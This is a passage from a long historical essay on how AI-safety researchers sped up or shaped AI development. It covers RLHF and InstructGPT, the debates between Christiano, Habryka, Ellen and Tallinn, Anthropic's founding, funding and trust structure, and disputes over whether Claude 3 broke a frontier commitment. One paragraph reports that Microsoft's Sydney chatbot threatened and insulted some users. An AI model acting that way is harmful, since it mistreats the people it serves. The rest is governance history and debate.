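GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which is often not what a user wants. If a user asked it a question, it might write several more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Irving had joined OpenAI in 2017 and built a team to apply RLHF to language models. The team finished its first project in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano ran the team until he left OpenAI at the start of 2021. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, took over.

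*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. People first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. The model then produced several answers to each request, people ranked them, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. This was a fairly small change from the backflip experiment, since people now compared pieces of text instead of video clips.

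Human evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger. The requests used in training came mostly from customers, who had typed them into earlier versions of InstructGPT through OpenAI's interface. So the commercial release that Amodei reportedly opposed supplied data for the method his team had started.

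It also reversed his intended order, because OpenAI scaled and sold GPT-3 before making its main safety improvements. The company began selling access in June 2020 and published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, although some customers had used early versions of InstructGPT before then.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free, simple web page. It used a newer model and applied the same approach to conversation. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Amodei, Brown, Kaplan and Christiano had left OpenAI about two years earlier, and the remaining staff, some of whom were also concerned about safety, turned the research into ChatGPT.

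### The case that they sped up AI

Remmelt Ellen published the fullest version of the charge in 2025, arguing that Amodei's circle behaved like capability researchers while describing their work as safety. Ellen is a critic of the AGI companies and has supported teams at AI Safety Camp, a research training programme. He called his article a one-sided case and relied heavily on Hao's book for events inside OpenAI.

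Ellen's strongest evidence is that the safety researchers had a choice. Colleagues suggested a slower approach, but Amodei pushed for the largest model that Microsoft's computers could train. Ellen also asks why people who feared a race would publish the scaling laws and the method behind GPT-3, since competitors could learn what to do from both. He thinks that if they wanted more time for safety research, they should have refused to scale up models and looked for allies to stop others from doing so.

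Hao's reporting gives some support to his view that the work drew others in. Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, which argued for larger language models. DeepMind gave that research more resources after GPT-3 appeared. Hao also reports that in April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, then the last important sceptic about Microsoft's investment. The demonstration satisfied him just enough for the deal to go ahead. Ellen infers that without such fast progress on language models, Microsoft might not have invested, and OpenAI could not have afforded GPT-3.

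The link to Microsoft's money is plausible, and it matters more than any single paper. But enlarging GPT-2 was also Radford's project, and OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons for wanting an impressive demonstration. Ellen acknowledges that Sutskever and others outside the safety community helped drive the scaling, but his conclusion doesn't clearly separate what the safety group did from what OpenAI did. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT at least a few years early. The safety group's share of that effect must be smaller, and he gives no way to calculate it.

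He also overstates how isolated the group was. By February 2020 other companies had already trained large transformer models, including Nvidia with 8 billion parameters, Google with 11 billion and Microsoft with 17 billion. None was close to GPT-3's 175 billion, and Google was still hesitant to spend heavily on them, so OpenAI was probably ahead, though others had noticed the same trend.

Ellen also misdates the GPT-3 paper to December 2020, when it was presented at a conference. OpenAI had posted it in May, before opening the commercial interface. The earlier date helps his argument, because competitors had the description seven months sooner than he thought.

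A more general weakness is that the accounts of many private events come from one book, by Hao. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied to Ellen that Hao is not a reliable source on the company, but did not name particular errors. The main facts do not depend on her, since the papers record who led the research and when it appeared. Her account of what Amodei argued inside OpenAI, and why, is harder to check.

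### Christiano's answer

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano wrote in an essay that he still thought his RLHF research had been worthwhile. In his view, the simplest plausible way to make AI safe is for people to judge what a system does and train it on those judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought this impractical because human judgement was too expensive. They had little interest in its deeper problems, or in ways to fix them, until somebody had made the basic version work.

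He also denied that RLHF had been very important commercially. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once they needed it. He guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten, and that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also thought it unwise to try to slow AI by keeping it bad at following instructions. He argued that people would then underestimate AI systems for longer, and that progress would be faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake, much as in the hardware overhang Bostrom had described.

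Oliver Habryka, who had called the community's role in founding the labs substantial, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He also pointed out that Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, was the only other laboratory to build its own RLHF system in the year and a half after GPT-3.

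Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a better underlying model, that OpenAI had trained it to converse directly with users, and that many more people could easily try it. He argued that people had not realised how good language models had become and would soon have found out anyway. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought the delay would have been closer to eight to sixteen weeks. These are rough guesses by informed people, but the gap between them is much smaller than the tone of the argument suggests, and both are far below the "few years" that Ellen proposes for OpenAI as a whole. Ellen's figure also measures something different, since a product can arrive years early and still bring AGI forward by much less.

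A few weeks later Microsoft released a chatbot, Sydney, that threatened and insulted some of its users. Habryka took this as a sign that RLHF mattered, because Microsoft seemed to have used simpler training. Another participant answered that Microsoft had probably done the simpler training badly. Nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it. InstructGPT is better evidence that human feedback made a large difference to users. But its researchers also trained it to imitate written examples, so the result does not show how well imitation alone could have worked.

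Christiano's defence works much better for RLHF than for GPT-3. He said the best argument for a negative impact concerned safety-minded people training language models, rather than RLHF. The scaling work was much closer to what critics mean by acceleration. It produced the most capable language model in the world and a forecast that others could use to improve on it, while its benefits for safety were mostly still to come.

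Christiano also admitted that he had expected the next safety methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, to start working on models of a few billion parameters. They needed models roughly a hundred times larger. This supports Amodei's claim that some safety research requires very capable models, which was the group's main reason for scaling, but it weakens the case for having hurried to build them. Christiano recognised that people could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on problems that suited smaller models. He still preferred to begin early, because he thought that solving simple problems in practice taught researchers things that theory could not.

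## The split from OpenAI and the funding of Anthropic

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei and several of the people who had made GPT-3 left OpenAI, and early in 2021 they started Anthropic. They did not trust OpenAI with AGI, just as OpenAI's founders had not trusted Google with it five years earlier. Much of Anthropic's early money came from investors who also worried about the dangers of AI.

Anthropic says it has seven co-founders. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) lists the positions they held on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading.

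| Co-founder | Work at OpenAI | Post in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Managed engineers and recruitment, later worked on safety and policy | President |
| Tom Brown | Built GPT-3's models | Chief compute officer |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Head of public benefit |
| Jared Kaplan | Led the scaling research, part-time | Chief science officer |
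| Sam McCandlish | Led the scaling research with Kaplan | Chief architect |
| Chris Olah | Studied how neural networks work inside | Head of the same research |

Some accounts add Ben Mann, who prepared data for GPT-3, and so count eight.

### Why they left

Amodei publicly confirmed one reason for leaving OpenAI, telling Bloomberg's Emily Chang that there was no point in arguing with someone when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he rejected two popular explanations, that he left over the Microsoft deal or because he opposed selling AI. He said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself, and that the disagreement was over how to do such things.

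His notes from OpenAI show what he meant in Microsoft's case. OpenAI's charter contained a "merge and assist" clause. According to Tech Brew, it meant that if another company came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing and give that company its resources. Bostrom had similarly urged competitors to merge. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's first investment, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the merge and assist clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it.

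In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman does not remember the exchange. This account comes from a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in his blog post *OpenAI #16*. The veto left OpenAI free to stop competing or to help a rival without merging, so Amodei's figure of 80% seems high. But he had made the charter clause his first condition, and he believed Altman had lied to him about it.

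Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* extends the complaint to GPT-3. She reports that Amodei and others told individual board members that Altman manipulated people who disagreed with him. The Amodeis described Altman's methods to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Sutskever and Murati, who stayed at OpenAI, made similar complaints three years later, so Amodei probably wasn't complaining only because he was about to start a competitor.

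The fullest account of the quarrels is a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, and much of what they heard was about power and credit. In 2017 Musk had Brockman and Sutskever list what each employee had contributed, and 10% to 20% of the 60 employees then lost their jobs. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him.

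Brockman later wanted to work on the language models. Daniela Amodei, who led that project with Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than let him join, and Altman reluctantly kept Brockman out. Dario also felt he received too little credit, and was angry in 2018 when Altman and Brockman arranged to meet Barack Obama without telling him. Early in 2020, Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said another executive had told him so. Daniela called in the executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

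One of the earlier disputes was about safety. In autumn 2017 an adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI might help AI companies and governments coordinate. Brockman thought OpenAI could use this idea to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered resigning.

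The evidence for the distrust of Altman therefore comes from Amodei's own words and notes, while the stories about Brockman and about credit come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom may still work for one side or the other. The motives are also hard to separate. At the end of 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board. That demand could come from ambition, or from fear of AGI and a belief that the chief executive misleads his colleagues. Hao concludes that the split was about both safety and power.

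### Why they started another laboratory

Amodei's group could have left without building frontier models, as Paul Christiano did when he left OpenAI at about the same time and started a non-profit for alignment research. They discussed whether to keep fighting inside OpenAI or pursue their own vision, and decided that if they were going to leave, they had to do it at once. They had limited time to raise money because of what their own research on scaling laws had shown. One of them told Hao that the laws meant the cost of training frontier models would keep "going up and up and up", so they were "on a clock".

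In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies such as OpenAI hoped to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. Public-good companies would do safety research and deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal mixture was 75% public good and 25% market. In the part of the memo that Hagey and Jin describe, he did not explain how a company could keep to that mixture if its research needed more and more money and only the market part earned any.

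### The first two rounds

Anthropic announced its first investment round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led it and Dustin Moskovitz took part. According to Ellen's 2025 critique of Amodei's circle, Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. Karnofsky was Daniela Amodei's husband, so he had a large personal interest in the company. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, also invested, so Anthropic was able to attract money from outside the safety community.

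The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. About $500 million of it came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then one of effective altruism's biggest donors. FTX invested four times as much as the whole first round had raised, but its Anthropic shares carried no votes, so Bankman-Fried gained no formal say in what the company did.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The lawyers winding up the exchange then sold its stake to repay creditors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% of the company. Institutional buyers paid a reported $884 million for about two-thirds of the shares in 2024, and the rest sold for roughly $450 million later that year. Together, the sales more than doubled FTX's money. If the estate had kept its shares and later share sales had diluted its holding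 from 8% to, say, 3%, the stake would have been worth $45 billion when Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion.

Tallinn has said that he invests in AI companies to displace investors who don't care about the danger. FTX's investment in Anthropic did this for two years, but ordinary financial investors ended up owning the shares. FTX's creditors received the profit, and Anthropic kept the $500 million FTX had invested.

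### The public benefit corporation and the trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and the most valuable one, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that its directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

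This lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but hardly anyone can make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, so the general public cannot. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room". Anthropic had said that the legal form was not enough, because it did not make directors accountable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests.

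Anthropic's answer was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust owns a special class of shares, Class T, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove directors. Its power grew in stages until it could choose a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, described the new arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Their account is friendly, but they wrote that the company regarded the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

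They also disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" for investors. The majority required rises over time, because Anthropic expects to need a firmer commitment as its technology becomes more powerful. Outsiders cannot tell how well this requirement protects the trust, since Anthropic has not published the trust agreement or the percentages. If Amazon and Google, its largest corporate investors, held most of the relevant shares, even a high threshold might be easy to reach.

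### Whether the trust constrains the company

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), describes who controlled the board in October 2026. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats that ordinary shareholders elected, and Yasmin Razavi, whose firm had invested in a later round, held the seat for preferred shareholders. The trust had four of the seven seats but had filled only three, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and two other business executives. While the fourth seat stayed empty, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken any tie between the trust's three directors and the other three.

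The stock market listing strengthened the founders further. They planned to hold, through a joint company, a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the directors the trust does not choose. The founders could therefore control that vote without owning half the company. Other employees were to receive Class E shares, which vote on only a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* stresses that the arrangement also provides for the time after the leaders have gone, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

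In 2023, OpenAI's staff overruled the directors by threatening to resign. Anthropic's founders and staff can overrule the trustees by voting, which avoids a crisis in which everyone might walk out and prevents a trust that has lost the whole company's confidence from destroying it. But this means the trustees can restrain the founders only if some of the founders or employees side with the trustees.

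The trust's early members included Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. More recent appointments include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's highest court. The trust's chairman, Neil Buddy Shah, praised Cuéllar's experience in law, governance and international affairs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic could answer that it needs trustees who understand powerful institutions, and that technical experts can advise them. But trustees who cannot judge whether a model is dangerous must rely on people who can, many of whom work for the company.

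The trust seems to protect Anthropic from its investors better than it protects the public from Anthropic, but that is still useful. Microsoft had a say over mergers at OpenAI after investing $1 billion, while Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot normally replace a majority of the board. Some employees also treat the trust as a condition of working there. One who joined in 2021 has said he would resign if it were abolished without a good replacement.

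### Why Tallinn invested and Dai declined

Ellen argued that the safety community should never have helped start Anthropic. Tallinn replied publicly in 2025, complaining that critics usually assume, wrongly, that AI would not have come, or not nearly as fast, without his investment. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, he wrote, and in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the founders. He believed the founders did not want the profit motive of venture capital "to play a big part in the initial strategy".

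He also said his policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. If AI progresses fast and his shares rise, he can give more when the work is most needed.

Wei Dai had declined to invest in the same round. He says that it valued Anthropic at $1 billion, and that the company had invited some rationalists and effective altruists to invest, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. He did not want to signal that another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough. He had formed his opinion of Amodei from *The Big Blob of Compute*, a private document in which Amodei set out his ideas about scaling. Dai mentioned his refusal publicly in 2023, because by then he thought it was fair to discuss the document.

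Dai considered a kinder explanation for the invitations, that Anthropic wanted people worried about AI to hold it to account. But as he remembers it, small investors would have bought their shares through a pooled fund, and its manager, who was not known for worrying much about AI risk, would have cast their votes. Dai could have lent the company his name, but he would have had no vote to restrain it with. Anthropic explained that start-ups commonly use this arrangement. Dai accepted that, but pointed out that a fund can also pass votes through to its members.

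Tallinn conceded that the criticism was fair from the perspective of functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, roughly, people should choose as if they were setting a policy for everyone who reasons as they do. If ten worried investors each consider putting $12 million into a laboratory, each can truthfully say that somebody else would replace such a small share. But if all ten think alike, they are together deciding whether people known for fearing AI will put $120 million into a new laboratory, and under FDT each should judge that larger decision.

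Dai, who devised a related theory, did not accept the compliment. He said he was too confused about how to apply such theories to use them, and suspected that different people's choices are hardly linked in the way the argument requires. He had relied instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense morality. He did not want to take part in something he thought increased the risk of extinction, or to have a financial reason to think well of Anthropic.

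The theory also settles less than Tallinn's concession suggests. If venture capitalists would have replaced the entire $120 million, a joint refusal by the ten investors, like a refusal by just one, would have changed who invested in the laboratory but not the size of its budget.

If Dai had invested $1 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and later share sales had cut his percentage to a third of what it was, he would have owned $500 million of shares at the listing. He said he didn't regret refusing to invest, partly because he finds it hard to identify people to fund who won't end up doing more harm than good.

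### If the money bought only freedom and recruits

Tallinn's claim about replacement is plausible for the first round. In the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, venture capitalists put $65 million into Adept, a start-up co-founded by a former OpenAI vice-president, and Mustafa Suleyman's Inflection raised $225 million. The team that had built GPT-3 could probably have raised $124 million too, though perhaps not as quickly. Ellen came to accept that Anthropic could have raised a few hundred million dollars.

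The claim is weaker for the second round, which Tallinn's argument does not really cover. FTX alone invested more than twice what Inflection raised, in exchange for non-voting shares in a company that had not yet released a product. Other investors might have offered less, or demanded voting rights and earlier sales. If safety-minded investors let Anthropic do its early research on a larger scale than the market would have funded, most of that effect came from Bankman-Fried.

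If venture capitalists had replaced every dollar, though, the founders would have had the same computers but less freedom. An investor seeking profit would probably have wanted a seat on the board and a product soon, and might have objected to the trust. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it. A more commercial board might have launched it before ChatGPT and started the chatbot boom some months earlier. On this assumption, Tallinn and Moskovitz slowed AI slightly, but only because the founders used their freedom to wait.

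Recruitment could have had the opposite effect. Another participant in the debate argued that most of Anthropic's early staff went there because safety people seemed to endorse it, and that the endorsement therefore accounts for a large part of the company's value. Tallinn thought it plausible that naming such investors helped to recruit the first staff, but wasn't sure. What the recruits would otherwise have done matters as much as their number. If twenty researchers would have stayed at OpenAI, their move shifted skilled labour from one frontier laboratory to another. If they would have joined a university or a non-profit, independent safety research lost twenty people to Anthropic, even though some of them did safety research there.

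Dai's main objection still holds even if Tallinn is right about the money. Venture capitalists could have replaced the $124 million, but their investment could not have shown worried young researchers that people who feared AI had chosen to back Anthropic. Tallinn wrote that the fear of signalling approval gave him pause, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky and Soares at about the time of the investment. But he did not think that declining to invest would obviously have made the world better.

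Tallinn could, in principle, have invested and published his doubts, as Ellen suggested investors should. The participant who stressed recruitment doubted that this would work, because start-ups tend to shut critical investors out of later funding rounds. He also saw a danger to the investors themselves, because lobbying for a law that would hurt Anthropic would cost them a great deal of money, and the people around them would press them to take the company's side.

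If Anthropic would have grown just as fast without Tallinn, his best argument for investing is that he can give away profits that venture capitalists would have kept. The fund that publishes much of his giving increased its grants from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, according to Ellen, and Tallinn says that about half his donations do not appear there. But he could not easily sell shares in a private company, and he admitted that his policy "does not work too well" if powerful AI arrives very soon. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion. The listing also gave early investors a public market on which they could eventually sell. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which Fortune estimated in October 2026 could be worth nearly $80 billion. If a small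 part of that goes to safety research, the field will have far more money than Tallinn could have given it in 2021. Most of it would come from people whose fortunes depend on the company that the research may need to criticise.

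## Anthropic's move from safety laboratory to frontier competitor

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, about a year after its founding, and kept it private. In November 2026 its newest Claude set a record on a broad measure of AI ability, and the company's stock market value was well over $1 trillion. Many early supporters believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier forward. Some of them think it broke that promise in March 2024, while employees say it never made one.

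### The Claude that Anthropic kept private

*Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic's strategy statement of 8 March 2023, explains why the company at first kept Claude private. Anthropic had decided to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public. It had since begun to deploy Claude because the model was no longer so far ahead of what people could already use.

Anthropic's reason for not releasing Claude in 2022 implies that the model was better than any public one at the time, which outsiders cannot check. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so the decision delayed the chatbot boom by about eight months at most. It also hurt Anthropic commercially, because OpenAI became the famous company and Anthropic had to catch up. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper co-written by Helen Toner, praised Anthropic for this restraint, and Altman resented the paper.

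A company that waits to release its technology until others have something nearly as good lets its least cautious competitor decide when it releases. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had much less reason to wait.

### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

In the same statement, Anthropic repeated the argument Amodei had made at OpenAI, that safety research needs very capable models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods do not work on small models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a written list of principles. Anthropic added that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only someone with a large model could prove it.

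Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off. It wanted to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but it did not want the most careful researchers to work only on systems far behind the frontier.

Anthropic generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It was much vaguer about products, and aimed only to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It made no promise there never to release the best model on the market, but a reader who learned on the same page that Anthropic had held back Claude could easily have expected it to go on doing so.

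The statement also described what Anthropic would do if AI proved impossible to make safe. The company would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm", and until it had good evidence to the contrary, it would assume that this might be the case. The statement included no test for deciding whether it was. Instead of setting a rule about the frontier, Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards.

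### The pitch to investors

In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic fundraising document. The company planned a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day, and expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months to build it. Training would take about 10^25 operations, roughly thirty times as many as GPT-3 took, so TechCrunch exaggerated when it called the figure several orders of magnitude beyond the biggest existing models.

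Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This alarmed people in the safety community more than the numbers did, because it sounded like an argument for racing. They learned of it from a journalist, a month after the statement of strategy.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, thought the pitch could be consistent with restraint, because a company could keep its best model private and sell a slightly weaker one. Newcomers would stay out of the market, knowing that the leader could release something better whenever they became a threat. Others in the discussion doubted that investors would pay billions for a promise never to sell the best product. Branwen pointed out that OpenAI had raised even more while telling investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

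His reading could be right, but only if investors understood a subtle plan that does not appear in the leaked passages. Anthropic more probably stressed its ambition to investors and its caution to the safety community.

Anthropic then raised much larger sums. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, and by the end of 2024 it had doubled its commitment to $8 billion. Google, which already owned DeepMind, agreed in October 2023 to invest up to $2 billion. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computers and sell Claude to their cloud customers. Bostrom had recommended that competitors invest in one another, but nobody has shown that Google's stake made Google or Anthropic more careful.

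The partners' formal power is small. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock market listing, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". But a company that will soon need more money has reason to keep its investors happy. In a 2025 memo to staff about raising money from Gulf states, Amodei acknowledged that the prospect of future investment could give such backers "some soft power". He proposed taking as much money as Anthropic could get without conditions, and no more.

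One critic infers such influence from Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. He says the company fought hard against a rule that would have made cloud providers identify their customers, and that this rule affected Amazon but hardly affected Anthropic.

### Claude 3

For a year, Anthropic's public models were less capable overall than OpenAI's. Claude 2, released in July 2023, could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT, but was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

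On 4 March 2024 Anthropic announced Claude 3 and wrote that the largest version, Opus, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks". It also wrote that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Critics replied that either Opus was the best model and Anthropic was pushing the frontier, or the announcement was misleading.

The evidence was mixed. Anthropic had compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and conceded in a footnote that engineers had obtained higher scores from a newer version. When a LessWrong user collected the published results, the newer GPT-4 scored higher than Opus on every test for which both had results. It also scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3 on a set of 267 word puzzles from the New York Times. But Opus had beaten the original GPT-4 by a wide margin on one hard set of graduate-level science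 questions, and no comparable result existed for the newer version.

One commenter first wrote that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier. After using it for his own work for a full day, he kept that judgement but added that Opus advanced the frontier "at least a little", particularly in coding. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought that Opus was at most a modest improvement. He did not consider its release a flagrant breach of any policy, but he thought Anthropic had put a lot of effort into implying that it would not release such a model. He also expected the release to put pressure on OpenAI to release its next model sooner.

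### What people say they were told

The accusation of a broken promise is based mostly on private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in the first round, understood from Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". He later removed the post saying this, but others had quoted it.

Branwen talked to Amodei at some length in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. He came away believing that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell only "second-best models" and wait for somebody else to move first. He thought the first two public versions of Claude fitted this policy.

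Moskovitz and Branwen both reported what Amodei had told them, but neither published a document or an exact quotation. A third account, from the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, is even weaker evidence because it is available only second-hand. A critic wrote in 2025 that Singh had the same impression as Moskovitz.

Amodei's public remarks from the period are less specific. In a 2022 Future of Life Institute podcast, he said Anthropic should not be "racing ahead or trying to build models that are way bigger" than other organisations' models. He wanted to do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Releasing a model slightly better than GPT-4 a year after GPT-4 does not obviously contradict these remarks.

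Some of Anthropic's staff don't recall a commitment not to advance the state of the art. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research there, wrote in March 2024 that he never got the impression of one when he was trying to understand the company's strategy before joining. He described the early approach as thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. He said the strategy had since become more explicit, because Anthropic now published safety commitments and would build and release models only within them. Other employees told a critic at a social event that holding back had perhaps been a "de facto" priority for a time but never a policy, according to the critic's account, which was written from memory.

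Nearly all of these accounts can be true at once. Amodei may have described what Anthropic was actually doing in 2022, and his listeners may have mistaken that description for a pledge. One participant in the debate guessed that the plan changed between late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT turned AI into a race. No published evidence shows that Amodei lied.

Even on that reading, Anthropic was at fault. Its reputation for holding back helped it attract staff and goodwill, and it did not publicly correct the impression when its plans changed. Its defenders answer that its September 2023 policy had made the new approach clear, since the policy's limits depended on safety measures and not on how Anthropic compared with rivals. But several people who had read the policy still believed that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier, and thought the policy set out how it would scale while doing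 so.

The promise Moskovitz remembered, not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier "with a launch", allows small improvements and doesn't limit what a company builds in private. Anthropic may have kept such a promise with Claude 3, but that is much harder to say of the models it released in 2026.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's public case for competing is an idea it calls the race to the top. In an ordinary race, each company cuts back on safety because the others do. Amodei hoped to reverse this by adopting a safety practice first and showing that a company could do so and still succeed, which would put pressure on competitors to follow. He hoped governments would eventually make the practice compulsory. He told TIME that he wanted to move the whole industry to a point "where everyone can be the good guy", rather than divide companies into good and bad ones. A company can have this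 influence only if it is successful enough for its competitors to care what it does.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to how much harm they could do, and committed the company to stronger protections before it trained or released models at a higher level. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

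Anthropic shares the credit for responsible scaling policies. A team at Paul Christiano's non-profit had helped develop the idea, and the British government asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Christiano, who had by then joined Anthropic's trust, thought such policies made a pause more likely if protections fell behind. But he wrote that they were no substitute for regulation, and that a global, enforced pause would reduce the risk further. Oliver Habryka objected to the name, which he thought implied that scaling responsibly was clearly possible and that a laboratory should normally carry on.

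A race to the top also depends on the leader keeping its own standards once they become expensive. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to arrange its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Later versions left this out, and according to the critic who wrote in 2025, Anthropic never announced the change. He also found that:

- In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below.
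- In May 2025, a week before it first released a model under its third safety level, it narrowed the protection that this level required against theft by its own staff.

Each change to the policy may have had a sensible reason, since Anthropic wrote the first version before anyone had tried to apply such a policy. But competitors could learn from the changes that a company may relax a commitment as its deadline approaches.

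Anthropic has also followed its rivals, and in one case embarrassment at OpenAI improved its behaviour. Anthropic had required some departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI abandoned similar terms in May 2024 after they became public. Anthropic addressed its own that July, when Habryka disclosed them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that the company had recently been removing the terms because they conflicted with its mission, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, answered that his had been very explicit that he could not.

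A company strong enough to make rivals copy its safety practices will also give them a reason to match its models. In October 2024 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to release a model that could operate a computer by itself, moving the cursor and clicking on what it saw. Three months later OpenAI released an agent that used a web browser. OpenAI was surely working on it already, so Anthropic probably did not cause that release. Rivals may likewise have adopted their safety frameworks without Anthropic's influence.

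### The reply from Anthropic's staff

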